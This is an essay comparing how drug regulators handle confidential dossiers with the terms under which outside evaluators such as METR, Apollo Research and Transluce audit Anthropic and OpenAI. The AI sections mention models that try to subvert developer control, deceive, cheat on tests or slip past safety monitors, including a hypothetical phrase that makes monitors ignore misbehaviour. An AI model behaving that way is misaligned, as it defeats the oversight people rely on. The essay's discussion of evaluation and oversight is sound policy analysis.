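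Despite these rules, one FDA chemist spent several years looking up pending decisions in an internal database and trading drug companies' shares before the decisions were announced. He used accounts in other people's names and made about $3.7 million. He didn't need to copy any files, because knowing whether a drug would be approved was enough to trade on. Investigators eventually installed software on his work computer that recorded what he was viewing, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

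Before approval, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) bars the FDA from disclosing that an application exists unless its existence is already public. After approval, the agency publishes the label, its approval letter and redacted versions of its own reviews, which for a new active ingredient should appear within 30 days. The manufacturing process and patient-level data stay secret, so an outsider can check the reviewers' reasoning but can't repeat their calculations.

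### The drug master file

Many drug companies buy their active ingredients from suppliers that have their own secrets. Suppose a supplier has found a cheap way to purify an ingredient and sells the ingredient to five tablet makers. The FDA needs to know how the supplier makes it, but the supplier does not want its customers to know, because any of them could copy the method or take it to a cheaper factory.

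A drug master file solves this by letting the supplier go straight to the regulator:

1. The supplier sends the FDA a confidential file on its process, factory and quality tests.
2. It writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file for a particular tablet maker. According to FindLaw's *Drug master files*, which reproduces the regulation, it can restrict the authorisation to particular products.
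3. The tablet maker puts a copy of the letter in its own dossier.
4. The FDA's reviewers open the file and assess it together with the tablet maker's application.
5. If they find a fault, they send the details to the supplier. They tell the tablet maker that the file has a problem and roughly what it concerns.

Under the regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), the customer can rely on the information "without the holder having to disclose" it. No law requires a supplier to set up a master file, and the FDA can't open one without the letter, as Johnson (2026), an FDA supervisor, explained to the industry. The agency doesn't approve master files. According to FDA guidance, it reviews their technical contents only in connection with an application that refers to them, so a file that no customer has cited may have gone unread for years.

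The European version divides the file into an open part and a closed part. The tablet maker gets the open part, which contains what it needs to use the ingredient safely, and only regulators see the closed part.

The weakness of letting only the regulator see the supplier's full process is that the tablet maker answers for a product it does not fully understand, and everyone else depends on the regulator to spot dangers. In 2018 a customer of Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese supplier of the blood pressure drug valsartan, noticed an unexplained peak in a laboratory test. The supplier had changed its process years earlier, and the new one produced small amounts of NDMA, a probable carcinogen. Tablet makers had been testing for the impurities they knew about. A tablet maker that had seen the full process might have thought to look for NDMA, though regulators who could see it did not.

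### Data exclusivity

The master file keeps information from the people who could exploit it, while data exclusivity protects the owner even if a competitor has read everything.

Suppose the arthritis company spent $300 million testing its drug on 5,000 patients, and a generic company wants to sell a copy. The generic company would normally spend perhaps $2 million testing the copy on a few dozen healthy volunteers to show that it reaches the bloodstream like the original. It would ask the FDA to rely on the arthritis company's trials for evidence that the drug is safe and works.

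For a fixed time, exclusivity stops the FDA from accepting a generic application that relies on the original company's trial data. For a new active ingredient, a generic company usually can't apply until five years after the original's approval, or four if it challenges a patent. Under long-standing EU rules, it must wait eight years to rely on the data and ten to sell the copy. It may run its own trials at any point, but it would have to spend the $300 million itself. Stealing the original company's results would save it very little, because the regulator would not accept them.

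Exclusivity is separate from patents, which cover inventions and can expire or fail in court. It is also easy to enforce, because the FDA can check whether a generic company's application relies on protected data without having to investigate what the company knows or how it found out.

The protection depends on a regulator that controls sales, so it does nothing in a country that lets companies rely on foreign data immediately. For the same reason, it would do little for an AI training method, which a competitor can use without anyone's permission. It also covers only reliance on the data, so it does not stop a competitor from reading about a failed trial and designing a better one for its own drug.

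### Tamiflu and the missing trial reports

In the 2000s many governments stockpiled Tamiflu, a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche, in case of a pandemic. Britain spent about £424 million on it, partly in the belief that it prevented complications such as pneumonia.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had endorsed this belief. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's conclusion rested on a paper that pooled ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data, and Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers declined to sign. The EMA gave them parts of some reports in 2011, and Roche released the full reports in 2013 after a long public campaign.

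A full clinical study report can run to thousands of pages. It contains the trial's original plan, the forms doctors filled in and detailed tables of results, where a journal article might have ten pages. The reviewers published their findings on Tamiflu in 2014, from 20 trials:

- Adults who took it felt better after 6.3 days instead of 7, a gain of about 17 hours.
- They were no less likely to go to hospital, as far as the trials could show.
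- Fewer of them reported pneumonia, but most trials had not confirmed the diagnosis properly. In trials that used a more detailed form for recording it, the benefit was not statistically significant.
- About one more adult in 22 vomited, and about one more in 27 felt sick.
- People who took the drug to avoid catching flu were 55% less likely to develop symptoms.

Not everyone accepted this. A 2015 study by Dobson and colleagues, funded with money from Roche, pooled patient-level data and looked at people with confirmed flu. In that group, it found fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest complications that needed antibiotics. Full access gave both sides the same trials to argue about, but it did not settle the argument.

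The FDA had the patient data, reran the analysis, and reached a more cautious conclusion than the published papers did. Years before governments finished buying Tamiflu, the American label said that the drug had not been shown to prevent bacterial complications. But outsiders could not see the evidence behind that one sentence, and many of them believed the papers instead.

### Publishing trial reports in Europe

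The EMA adopted Policy 0070 in 2014, while the Tamiflu dispute was still recent. Under the policy, the agency publishes the clinical reports from applications it has finished assessing, including applications that were withdrawn. It published the first reports in October 2016. They include clinical summaries, study reports and trial plans, but not the manufacturing module. A second phase would add patient-level data, but Mondaq reports that it is unlikely to start soon.

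A company can propose to black out commercially confidential information, but it has to justify each redaction, and the EMA decides. The EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the first year's results. The agency published 1,308,244 pages on 50 medicines. Companies proposed 454 redactions on commercial grounds, and the EMA rejected 345 (76%) of them. Commercial redactions remained on 134 pages, about one in 10,000.

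The most common reason for rejection, in 216 cases, was that the company had not justified the redaction well enough. In 172 cases the information was already public, and some proposals failed for more than one reason. The clinical redactions that the EMA accepted mostly concerned details of laboratory methods, plans for future development and supplier contracts.

The figure of one page in 10,000 may understate how much confidential material companies have, because they can decide what to write in trial reports. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others that the safest course was to leave confidential material out of the reports, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. If companies follow that advice, publication makes the regulator's work harder, because it gets a less complete report and has to ask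 for the rest.

Publication has also taken more work than the EMA expected. The agency missed its own target of publishing within 60 days of approval, and it stopped publishing for most medicines after Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. According to its *Clinical data publication* page, it resumed publishing with new active substances assessed from September 2023 and planned to widen the scope from April 2025. The EMA's *KEY FIGURES IN 2025* lists 5,370 documents published from 92 procedures that year.

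People can also ask the EMA for documents it has not published. *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, from cep, describes the best-known court case about such a request. A drug company asked for a study report on Translarna, a drug sold by another company, PTC Therapeutics. The EMA agreed to release the report with some redactions, and PTC sued, arguing that the agency should presume the whole report confidential.

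PTC lost in January 2020, along with MSD, which had brought a similar case over a veterinary medicine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) sets out the reasoning. The agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but it does not have to. Before the agency decides, a company that objects must say which passages would harm it and how. PTC had not done this, and its later explanations did not count. The companies also argued that releasing the reports while exclusivity lasted would disrupt decisions on generic versions. The court replied that those decisions would be separate from the one on the original drug, which was already closed.

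The judges disagreed with the court's own Advocate General, whose opinion had favoured the companies (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*). Their ruling shifted responsibility for justifying secrecy to the owner of the information, who usually knows best what is valuable.

### The FDA's rejection letters

Until 2025 the FDA published a rejection letter only if it later approved the drug. Otherwise the public relied on the company's account of why the FDA rejected it. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts that the letters gave 687 reasons for rejection and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, about 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one press release mentioned this.

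In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a database. All of them concerned drugs it had later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch (2025), *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The bigger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

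The policy has been unsteady since then:

- On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It asked the agency to warn companies before publishing a letter and let them object. BioSpace reports that it wanted them to have ten days.
- The FDA stopped releasing letters that month. It confirmed the pause in July and then, within days, published 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech.
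- By November 12 the releases appeared to have stopped again (Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

The petition makes a serious legal argument. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports that the petition counted 127 letters on unapproved drugs, of which at least 36 (28%) revealed applications nobody had previously made public. The FDA's own regulations forbid it to disclose such applications. The agency has proposed a rule that would drop the presumption of secrecy and has asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters, which suggests that existing law does not clearly allow their release.

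Companies have other complaints. Capricor, whose cell therapy for muscular dystrophy the FDA had turned down, said that the agency published the rejection letter without warning and had misread the company's data, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). A letter gives only the agency's side. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that investors may sue if a letter doesn't match what the company told them. That risk is real, but much of it falls on companies that left out the bad news, and preventing such omissions is one of the FDA's main reasons for publishing the letters.

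Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reports that Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her co-authors suggest borrowing the European procedure. The company would mark the exact lines it wanted to hide and explain why, and the FDA would make the final decision. This seems a fair compromise, although it would be slow if the FDA copied Europe closely, because the EMA contacts companies six months before their redaction proposals are due.

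Staff also have to redact the letters before the FDA can publish them. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, considered publishing them but decided against it. He later wrote that the problem was "never industry objections; it was FDA resources". The agency's staff shortage can only have made this worse.

### How much publication costs companies

The petition's main policy objection is that rejection letters give competitors a roadmap. The FDA says the letters help companies avoid common mistakes. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* (Kroetsch, 2026) points out that the petition accepts this and presents it as proof of the harm.

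A company might spend three years and $100 million on a trial, only for the FDA to reject the drug because the trial measured the wrong outcome. A competitor that reads the rejection letter can immediately start a trial that measures a better one, without paying for the failed trial first. Patents and exclusivity still protect the first company's drug, but they don't preserve its lead over the competitor.

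Kroetsch answers that the FDA's view of what counts as good evidence should not belong to one company, and that volunteers should not have to take part in a second trial that is bound to fail. I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶e̶ ̶a̶b̶o̶v̶e̶

 example, the second trial would expose hundreds of people to a drug and teach nobody anything new. The first company's loss is real, but so is the benefit to everyone else.

Nobody has measured well how much companies lose from disclosure. Kroetsch found few studies, and none closely matched this case. The petition gives examples of confidential details that the FDA failed to redact, but Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* rejects all of them. In Europe, PTC and MSD lost because they had not explained the harm in time, not because the courts found there was none. Companies would also rarely find out that a competitor had redesigned a trial after reading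 their report.

Competitors seem to find the documents useful, since most of the 732 requests for access that the EMA received in 2025 came from the drug industry. But if publication had seriously harmed companies, some of them would probably have documented it by now, so publishing clinical reports most likely does modest harm. This conclusion doesn't extend to manufacturing methods, which neither agency publishes.

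### The theft from the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020 the EMA announced that hackers had broken into its systems and taken documents on Covid-19 vaccines, including the one from Pfizer and BioNTech, which the agency was about to approve. The companies said their own systems had not been breached. As with the bank regulator's stolen email, good security at the companies did not protect the copies they had sent to the regulator.

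Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021, and the thieves had altered them. According to the EMA, the individual emails were genuine, but the thieves had selected messages from different people's mailboxes, combined them and added titles. The agency said this could undermine trust in vaccines.

Some of the emails discussed a concern EMA staff had in November 2020 that commercial batches contained less intact RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, than the trial batches. Reviewers are supposed to raise such questions, and the companies had resolved this one to the agency's satisfaction before approval. A reader who saw only the emails raising the concern could easily have thought the agency was hiding a defect.

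Altered leaks are hard to rebut when the originals are secret. The agency can say that a document is misleading, but proving it may require publishing more of what the agency promised to protect. A regulator could decide in advance which records it would release after a theft, and keep signed copies that outsiders could compare with the leaked versions.

### No dossier, no sale

Drug companies put up with all this because they can't sell the drug otherwise. If the arthritis drug would bring in $1.2 billion a year, each month of delay costs about $100 million in sales. The company therefore has a strong reason to answer the FDA's questions within days, let inspectors into its factories and pay an application fee of more than $4 million. The FDA can reject the application if the evidence is missing or unconvincing, without having to prove that anything is wrong.

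The same incentive makes companies accept the risk of leaks and publication. A company that refused to deal with the EMA would lose the whole EU market to keep a few pages confidential. Every company complied with Policy 0070 in its first year, even for drugs it had withdrawn.

A company has much less incentive to cooperate with the regulator once its drug is on sale, because delay then prolongs sales instead of holding them up. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, based on early evidence and on condition that the company ran another trial to confirm the benefit. The trial found no benefit when it reported in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until 2023.

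## Evaluators working inside AI companies

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, cannot stop an AI company from releasing a model the way the FDA can stop a drug company from selling a drug. It sees only what a developer agrees to show it and publishes on terms the developer has accepted. Those terms determine how much METR can share of what it learns, and they have varied widely, even between its projects at a single company.

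In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who are auditors working inside the company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal to attack it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

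### Which terms covered which work

Between October 15 and November 5, Anthropic and METR published news of three arrangements that are easy to confuse. The table adds a fourth, METR's short September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, published September 1 | Ten business days of queries, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit it |
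| Team of six, announced October 15 | Internal tools, on company equipment | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Review of one section of a risk report, published October 20 | One internal report | Apparently a veto |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published November 5 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact anything non-public |

METR's team of six at Anthropic has the best terms. They work in the company's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make METR remove certain sensitive findings but cannot block a whole report. Published accounts differ on whether METR has used unreleased models. An auditor looking for cover-ups would want to use them, because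 Anthropic's staff found Claude Mythos Preview's worst behaviour while using it before release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. The other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

The review METR published on October 20, five days after the announcement, was much smaller. It covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, which deals with models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. If Anthropic did hold a veto over the review, its publication shows only that Anthropic was willing to allow it. Readers can't know how many reviews a veto has stopped, and an evaluator who knows about the veto may soften a criticism without being asked.

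Anthropic had a different kind of control over the Mythos 5.1 summary, because it could edit METR's first draft. METR then signed off on the text that appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR could have refused to sign off, which gave it some protection against a misleading edit, but readers of the final text can't tell which organization wrote each sentence.

METR began work on the November assessment on August 12, about a month before Amodei and Altman made their promises. METR explains at the top of the report that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. A reader who had heard in October that Anthropic could make only narrow redactions might have wrongly assumed that this limit applied to the November report.

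### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

In the November assessment, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase came from using AI to do the research. Outsiders could hardly answer either question from public information. If AI does enough of the research, each model could help produce the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement.

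METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to its study of Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computation used for training, staff numbers and how much the staff used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

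It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good answer looks like. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index, created by the research group Epoch, that combines many benchmark scores into a single number.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
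|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a multiple of 1.9 means it now rises by 19. A multiple of 1.1 would mean it rises by 11, which is barely an acceleration. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It matters a good deal which explanation is right, but the index alone isn't enough to tell.

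METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if a company's rate of improvement doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old rate and other factors, such as more staff or computing power, added 0.2. Without AI, the company would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain too, and thought non-AI factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

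Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew attention to another conclusion, that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If it is right, this is more worrying than the doubling itself. It is also harder to check from outside, because knowing whether a bottleneck is coming requires seeing what limits the company's researchers now, which Anthropic has every reason to keep from its competitors.

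### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version it gave METR was less definite. The central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded 2.

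METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but the two descriptions leave different impressions. Someone told "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and wouldn't know that the company thought the figure had plausibly passed 2 already. METR could not have found this by querying Claude. It had to read the private report alongside the public one, and it needed permission to publish the difference.

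METR published a companion review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could have redacted non-public information in this review as well, so it deserves some credit for letting an unfavorable conclusion through.

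### The missing evidence

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers".

Companies can reasonably worry that an evaluator's published findings will help their rivals. Suppose METR had learned that a new way of generating training data accounted for a third of the recent gains. Publishing that would help explain the acceleration, but it would also show rivals which technique to pursue. Research acceleration may be the worst subject for a public audit in this respect, because explaining why a company is getting faster largely means listing its trade secrets.

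In return, METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, but METR says that the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

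For example, a company might tell evaluators that a training method had cut the cost of an experiment by 40%. The evaluators could be allowed to write that they had seen evidence about the cost of experiments and that it affected their estimate, without naming the method or the figure. A reader would then know which conclusion rested on hidden evidence. Without such a table, a reader might assume the public charts were all the evidence and accept or reject the conclusion based on them alone.

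Readers can't judge from the table whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. If a hidden log plainly showed a break-in, most readers would be content for METR to confirm it. But other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and the redactions prevent them from examining it. The METR team itself seems not to have fully agreed, since Brinsa attributes the central estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on it.

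The redactions don't seem to have reduced the report's influence. Mowshowitz regretted them but found the main result consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying, and wrote that it led many people to expect faster progress. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report prompted some to call for regulation of recursive self-improvement. Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Both reactions are fair. People who trust METR learned something important in November, but the report contained little that might change the minds of those who don't.

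METR's earlier work at Anthropic left a much smaller gap. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the full and redacted versions of the report and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were convincing, whether the balance with the public's interest was reasonable, and whether any redaction was material to METR's own disagreements with the report.

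The redactions were small, covering technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR considered them justified but asked for one improvement. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR relied on that evidence. Anthropic agreed to add some detail to the public version, including the fact that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, but it kept the number private.

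That procedure is worth keeping for harder cases. Readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary when the evaluator says only that it mattered. If the evaluator can also say that a passage should have stayed in, the company has to defend its decision in public.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on November 16 that it had signed agreements with four organisations. The first phase, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, mainly concerns models in training and in use by the company's own staff.

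| Organisation | What it will examine | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Independent findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | A report on released models only |
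| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings as the work goes on |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records within the one run that OpenAI has selected. This freedom should let METR look for failures nobody has described yet, which is difficult for an evaluator who has to specify every question in advance.

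The six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They want to know whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. In the first stage, they will get unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

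Goodfire, which specialises in analysing models' internals, has a different job. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well be useful, but a consultant who helps repair a system is poorly placed to certify it afterwards. However, Mowshowitz also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, so it is unlikely to be desperate for OpenAI's approval.

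Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for this kind of arrangement. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI pays for the computation but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can test a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and read the models' raw reasoning. It can also review some of OpenAI's private tests and a large number of transcripts.

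Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees the company.

This access is much less valuable to outsiders because Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. If Transluce found that such a model cheated on tests and that OpenAI's own evaluations had missed the cheating, it could tell the committee but not the public. It could publish the same finding about a released model, subject to redaction. The committee, which has authority over the company, will get the complete report. But the committee would share the blame if OpenAI had ignored a problem, and outsiders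 couldn't tell that it had received bad news.

### Conversations with employees

Evaluators often need employees to point out what a company's documents leave out. NPR reports that Apollo Research's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

Another rule covers what Apollo can publish afterwards. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

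The rule protects against error, because engineers misremember things and an evaluator who published every casual remark would soon publish something false. But the approval list discourages the employees who have the most to say. Someone worried about a safety failure is unlikely to raise it if the evaluator's first duty is to tell the company about the conversation. A better rule would let the evaluator listen to anyone and require confirmation only before publication.

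Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said a real employee would find it very odd to have no Slack access and to be allowed to talk only to certain colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

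These answers are fair, but they do not address what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but he was equally firm that it had not kept the promise. He also collected objections from former OpenAI safety researchers who found the conditions unacceptable. This is a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. That follow-up will be a good test of whether OpenAI means to go further.

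### The dispute over publication rights

Companies and evaluators agree that some delay and redaction are necessary, but disagree on how much control the company should have. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments that included time to fix problems before findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The November agreements let OpenAI request delays as well as redactions.

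Delaying publication makes sense when somebody could exploit a finding. If Apollo discovered a phrase that made OpenAI's monitors ignore a model's misbehaviour, publishing it the same day would be irresponsible. The case for delay is much weaker when nobody can exploit the finding, such as when it shows that a company's test was badly designed. Major models have been appearing roughly every 110 days, so with a 90-day wait the public would often read about a model just as its successor arrived. A delay with no fixed end can block publication without anyone having to admit to blocking it.

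Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but unfavourable findings usually contain a lot of confidential information, so a company that dislikes a paragraph about a failed safeguard can nearly always object to some technical detail in it. The limit would be stronger if someone other than the company decided close cases, and if the evaluator could publish how many redactions it had disputed.

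For that reason, Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce and METR negotiated similar rights. Under any of these agreements, a company can withhold the evidence for a finding, but it can't stop the evaluator from disclosing that it did so. This gives the company some reason to withhold less, because it would be embarrassed by a report in which the evaluator repeatedly says it can't explain its findings. Anthropic accepted much of that embarrassment in November, so the deterrent is limited when a secret is valuable enough.

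### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all, and gives several reasons of uneven strength.

The first conflict of interest is personal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

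METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says that when it can't remove a conflict, it discloses it in the relevant assessment. Disclosure lets readers discount a report but doesn't make the evaluator more detached. AI safety is a small field, and most people who could evaluate a frontier model know someone who builds them, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave very few evaluators. But a small organisation can still keep people off assignments that involve their friends or former partners, so the size of the field doesn't justify accepting every tie. Gyges's suggestion that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly also seems sensible and fairly cheap.

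Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR is funded by donations and refuses cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, which Gyges estimates could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

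The objection to accepting tokens from companies is strongest when the tokens are used for work unrelated to the company that supplied them. An embedded evaluator who searches a company's confidential logs can hardly send them to a rival's model, so it makes sense for the company to provide the computing. But METR says it also uses company tokens for its own research and engineering, and those are closer to a gift. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the RAND grant is part of that total, it makes up about a seventh, which is enough to warrant disclosure but probably not enough to give the funder control over what METR writes.

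METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, and Anthropic had thousands. METR now has six people inside Anthropic, about a sixth of its staff, whereas JPMorgan once had about 110 bank examiners. A team of six can investigate a few questions well, as the November assessment shows, but it can't monitor the company and is far too small to be expected to notice most serious problems.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is evidence against outright capture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.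 It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

METR also published its original review next to an updated one and told readers to rely on the original, so that Anthropic's later corrections would not hide the criticism. It had been less open in 2025. An earlier version of that year's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After both sides made revisions, the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, with the earlier totals in a footnote. The revisions no doubt improved the report, but readers could not see most of what had been wrong with it.

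Three months after the May review, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before, so it has not punished criticism so far. This partly answers the objection Gyges ranks last, that METR knows Anthropic can throw it out if it doesn't "play nice". But nobody knows how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a profitable release. This objection may be the hardest to fix, because METR can hire more people, refuse tokens and keep friends apart, but it can't guarantee its own access.

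### Judgement that outsiders can't check

Even an entirely independent evaluator could be wrong, and its mistakes are hard to find when it works inside a company. METR's estimate of 2 was a judgement by a handful of people about evidence that most other researchers will never see. If a different team had looked at the same records and estimated 1.4, outsiders could not have determined which estimate was better.

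METR explained as much of its reasoning as it could. It reported a wide range, showed how the benchmark estimate changed under other methods, and gave two interpretations of an awkward result. Critics can dispute all of this, but they can't examine how METR got from the private evidence to the final number.

A more structured assessment would leave less to judgement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, such as "No model has attempted subversion in internal use", which one clear counterexample would refute. Readers of the result then know what the evaluator was looking for, even if the transcripts stay secret. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

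But a question like "how fast is the company accelerating?" is harder to break down into precise claims, and an evaluator who considered only such claims would have to skip it. For these questions, a second team could review the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed. This would take modest effort, perhaps a few weeks for two or three people, and the company would have to show its secrets to a few more outsiders.

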